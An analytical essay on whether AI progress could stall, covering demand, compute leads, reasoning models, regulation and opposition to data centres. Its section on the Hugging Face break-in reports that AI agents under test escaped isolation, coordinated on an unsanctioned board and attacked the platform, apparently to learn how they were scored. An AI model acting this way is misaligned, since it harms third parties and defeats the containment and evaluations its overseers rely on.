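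Falling prices can also increase total spending. Suppose a price cut of 1 percent raises use by e percent. If the price then falls 13-fold, spending changes by a factor of

13^(e − 1)

With e = 0.5, spending falls to 28 percent of its old level, and with e = 1.5 it rises 3.6-fold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the second pattern in AI and calls it a Jevons paradox. The term comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

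This is a good argument that demand for computing will keep growing, but a weaker argument that buyers want better models, since companies could instead spend the money on running enormous numbers of cheap ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a future like this: if computing costs fall fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years, even if the best models stop improving.

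A price premium is better evidence of demand for quality. Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in a year while much cheaper models were on sale. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so higher use must have added about $6 billion. Many customers evidently still pay for the best models, especially for programming.

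Other businesses have gained less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. In Gallup's third-quarter survey, 16 percent of American employees used AI daily. The McKinsey figure is crude, because it doesn't change when companies that already benefit start to benefit more. But it suggests that many companies haven't yet learned to use the models they have, and that a better model may do little for them.

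OpenAI's flat autumn revenue could be an early sign of saturation. The people who described it to the Wall Street Journal blamed a weak launch of its latest model, GPT-6.2, after which neither individuals nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped. Those customers may have preferred Anthropic's products. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue also levelled off, saturation would become more likely, but if it kept rising quickly, competition would be the better explanation.

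### When a lead in computing still matters

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a July workshop paper, argues that the answer depends on how buyers value performance. It compares a leading developer, whose training spending grows exponentially, with a smaller one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so the smaller developer also keeps improving, but more slowly.

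The gap between them eventually closes on any metric with a maximum, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly. On a metric without a maximum, the gap usually lasts, and closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is training compute. Raising compute from 10^13 to 10^26 operations adds only 0.69 to log log C.

Both kinds of metric can describe the same models. If a task takes n steps and a model makes a mistake on each with probability ε, it completes the task half the time when n ≈ 0.69/ε. The error rates below are invented to show the effect:

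| Developer | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, today | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Growing budget, today | 0.1% | 99% | 690 steps |
| Fixed budget, later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,900 steps |
| Growing budget, later | 0.0001% | 99.999% | 690,000 steps |

A programmer who checks the model's work every ten steps will soon see no difference between the two developers, but one who wants to hand over a whole project will see the gap grow from 10-fold to 100-fold. Chess is an example of the first case. Engines keep getting stronger, but a cheap phone already beats the world champion, so a human opponent gains nothing from a stronger engine.

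Fogelson and colleagues add that the gap on a bounded metric can widen for years before it closes. The result also depends on improvements in algorithms spreading to everyone, which secrecy could slow. In direct competition, a small lead can be worth a lot. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders each have a reason to outspend the other.

The case that demand is satisfied is therefore strong for some everyday uses and weak for long, difficult work. Demand would become the main limit on AI scaling if developers released clearly better models that could handle longer tasks and customers refused to pay more for them than for last year's models.

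### From larger models to longer reasoning

Until 2024, developers put most of their training compute into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They have since moved much of their effort to trial-and-error reinforcement learning and to inference compute, which lets a trained model work through a problem at length or try it several times.

The growth of pretraining seems to have slowed. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out earlier that year. By mid-2026, Grok 4 had been the largest known training run for about a year. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, a much larger one would have appeared by then. This evidence is only moderately strong, because developers now disclose so little that a larger run could have gone unrecorded.

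Capabilities improved faster over the same period. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The shift to reasoning models resembles the shift from fuel economy to horsepower in American cars, except that carmakers gave up gains on one measure to get more of another, while AI developers found a faster way to improve the same one. Models without reasoning also kept improving, so the older approach doesn't seem exhausted.

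The newer methods also have diminishing returns. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 chip-hours to study reinforcement learning and found that performance followed an S-curve as compute grew. The ceiling depended on the training recipe, which suggests that the method set the limit. But they measured success rates, which can't exceed 100 percent under any method. The same year, the philosopher Toby Ord used charts OpenAI had published to argue that reinforcement learning needed far more extra compute than longer reasoning did for the same gain.

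For inference compute, Fogelson and colleagues describe a common pattern when a model makes k attempts and a checker can recognise a correct one:

log(success rate) ≈ a × k^b

where a and b are negative. In a 2024 experiment by Bradley Brown and colleagues, the success rate of one model on a set of programming problems rose from 16 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. These two points give b ≈ −0.21. If the formula continued to hold, 2,500 attempts would solve about 70 percent of the problems and 25,000 about 80 percent. Each tenfold increase in computing adds less than the one before.

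A developer pays for pretraining once and can spread the cost over every user, but inference compute also adds to the cost of each answer. Using ten times as much makes an answer ten times as expensive to produce. Longer reasoning is worth the extra cost for a hard mathematical problem but rarely for a recipe. The largest gains that Bengio and colleagues report are accordingly in mathematics, software engineering and science.

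Redirected effort is the cause in this section with the best evidence of already affecting a metric, the size of pretraining runs, but it has not flattened capabilities. If the capabilities index stopped rising while developers kept spending more on reinforcement learning and inference, they could return to larger pretraining runs. Progress would truly stall only if those runs also failed to raise the index.

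### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

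The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents. Neither action has stopped development. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's index in November both came out after the break-in, so the incident has not caused a plateau like the one that ended airship travel. But lawsuits can take years, and a court could still impose expensive safeguards.

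Public opinion would support stricter rules. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls are a better measure of worry than of how much people would give up for slower progress.

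Opposition to data centres has had more direct effects. The research group Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in the previous ten months combined. In November 2026, Futurism described voters as having delivered an "overwhelming rebuke" to data centres, and reported that OpenAI still planned to build more. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a one-year dispute delays it seriously. Such disputes have less effect on total capacity because a company can often build in another county or country, although a national moratorium would be much harder to avoid.

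### A wait between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

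The effect of the wait depends on what researchers do in the meantime. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months. If all work stopped for 90 days each time, the cycle would lengthen from 182 days to 272, and progress would slow by a third. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, so even then the pace would be

1.9 × 182/272 ≈ 1.3

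times what it was before the acceleration. In practice researchers would keep working with the previous model, so the slowdown would be smaller.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules written by leading companies would protect them from competitors. Large companies could indeed afford mandatory evaluators more easily than small ones, though the proposal also restricts Anthropic itself. Voluntary coordination could expose companies to lawsuits. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors. A law would be safer for the companies than a private agreement, but Congress would have to pass one.

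### Slower releases and slower development

Companies may also hold models back themselves. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

A company that stops releasing models can keep improving them. Public benchmarks would then flatten while internal capabilities continued to rise, and outsiders could easily mistake the flattening for a limit on the technology. Evaluators with access to internal data, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could tell the difference long before outsiders. Withholding models would eventually slow development too, because the company would lose revenue that pays for chips. Anthropic has also said that keeping a model internal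 does not make it safe.

A rule in one country has a similar weakness. If the United States slowed its developers, Chinese developers could continue. Their best open models are only some months behind the best public American ones. But Chinese developers have less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site. An American rule could slow progress on the most advanced models for a while, but a long slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

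Such an agreement is at an early stage. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. To enforce limits on training, each side would also need a way to check the other's data centres.

The case that law or public opposition limits AI progress today is weak. It could strengthen faster than the case for any of the other causes, because a government can change a rule within weeks of a serious accident. The clearest sign of such a limit would be a regulator refusing to allow a larger training run for which a developer already had the chips, money and design.
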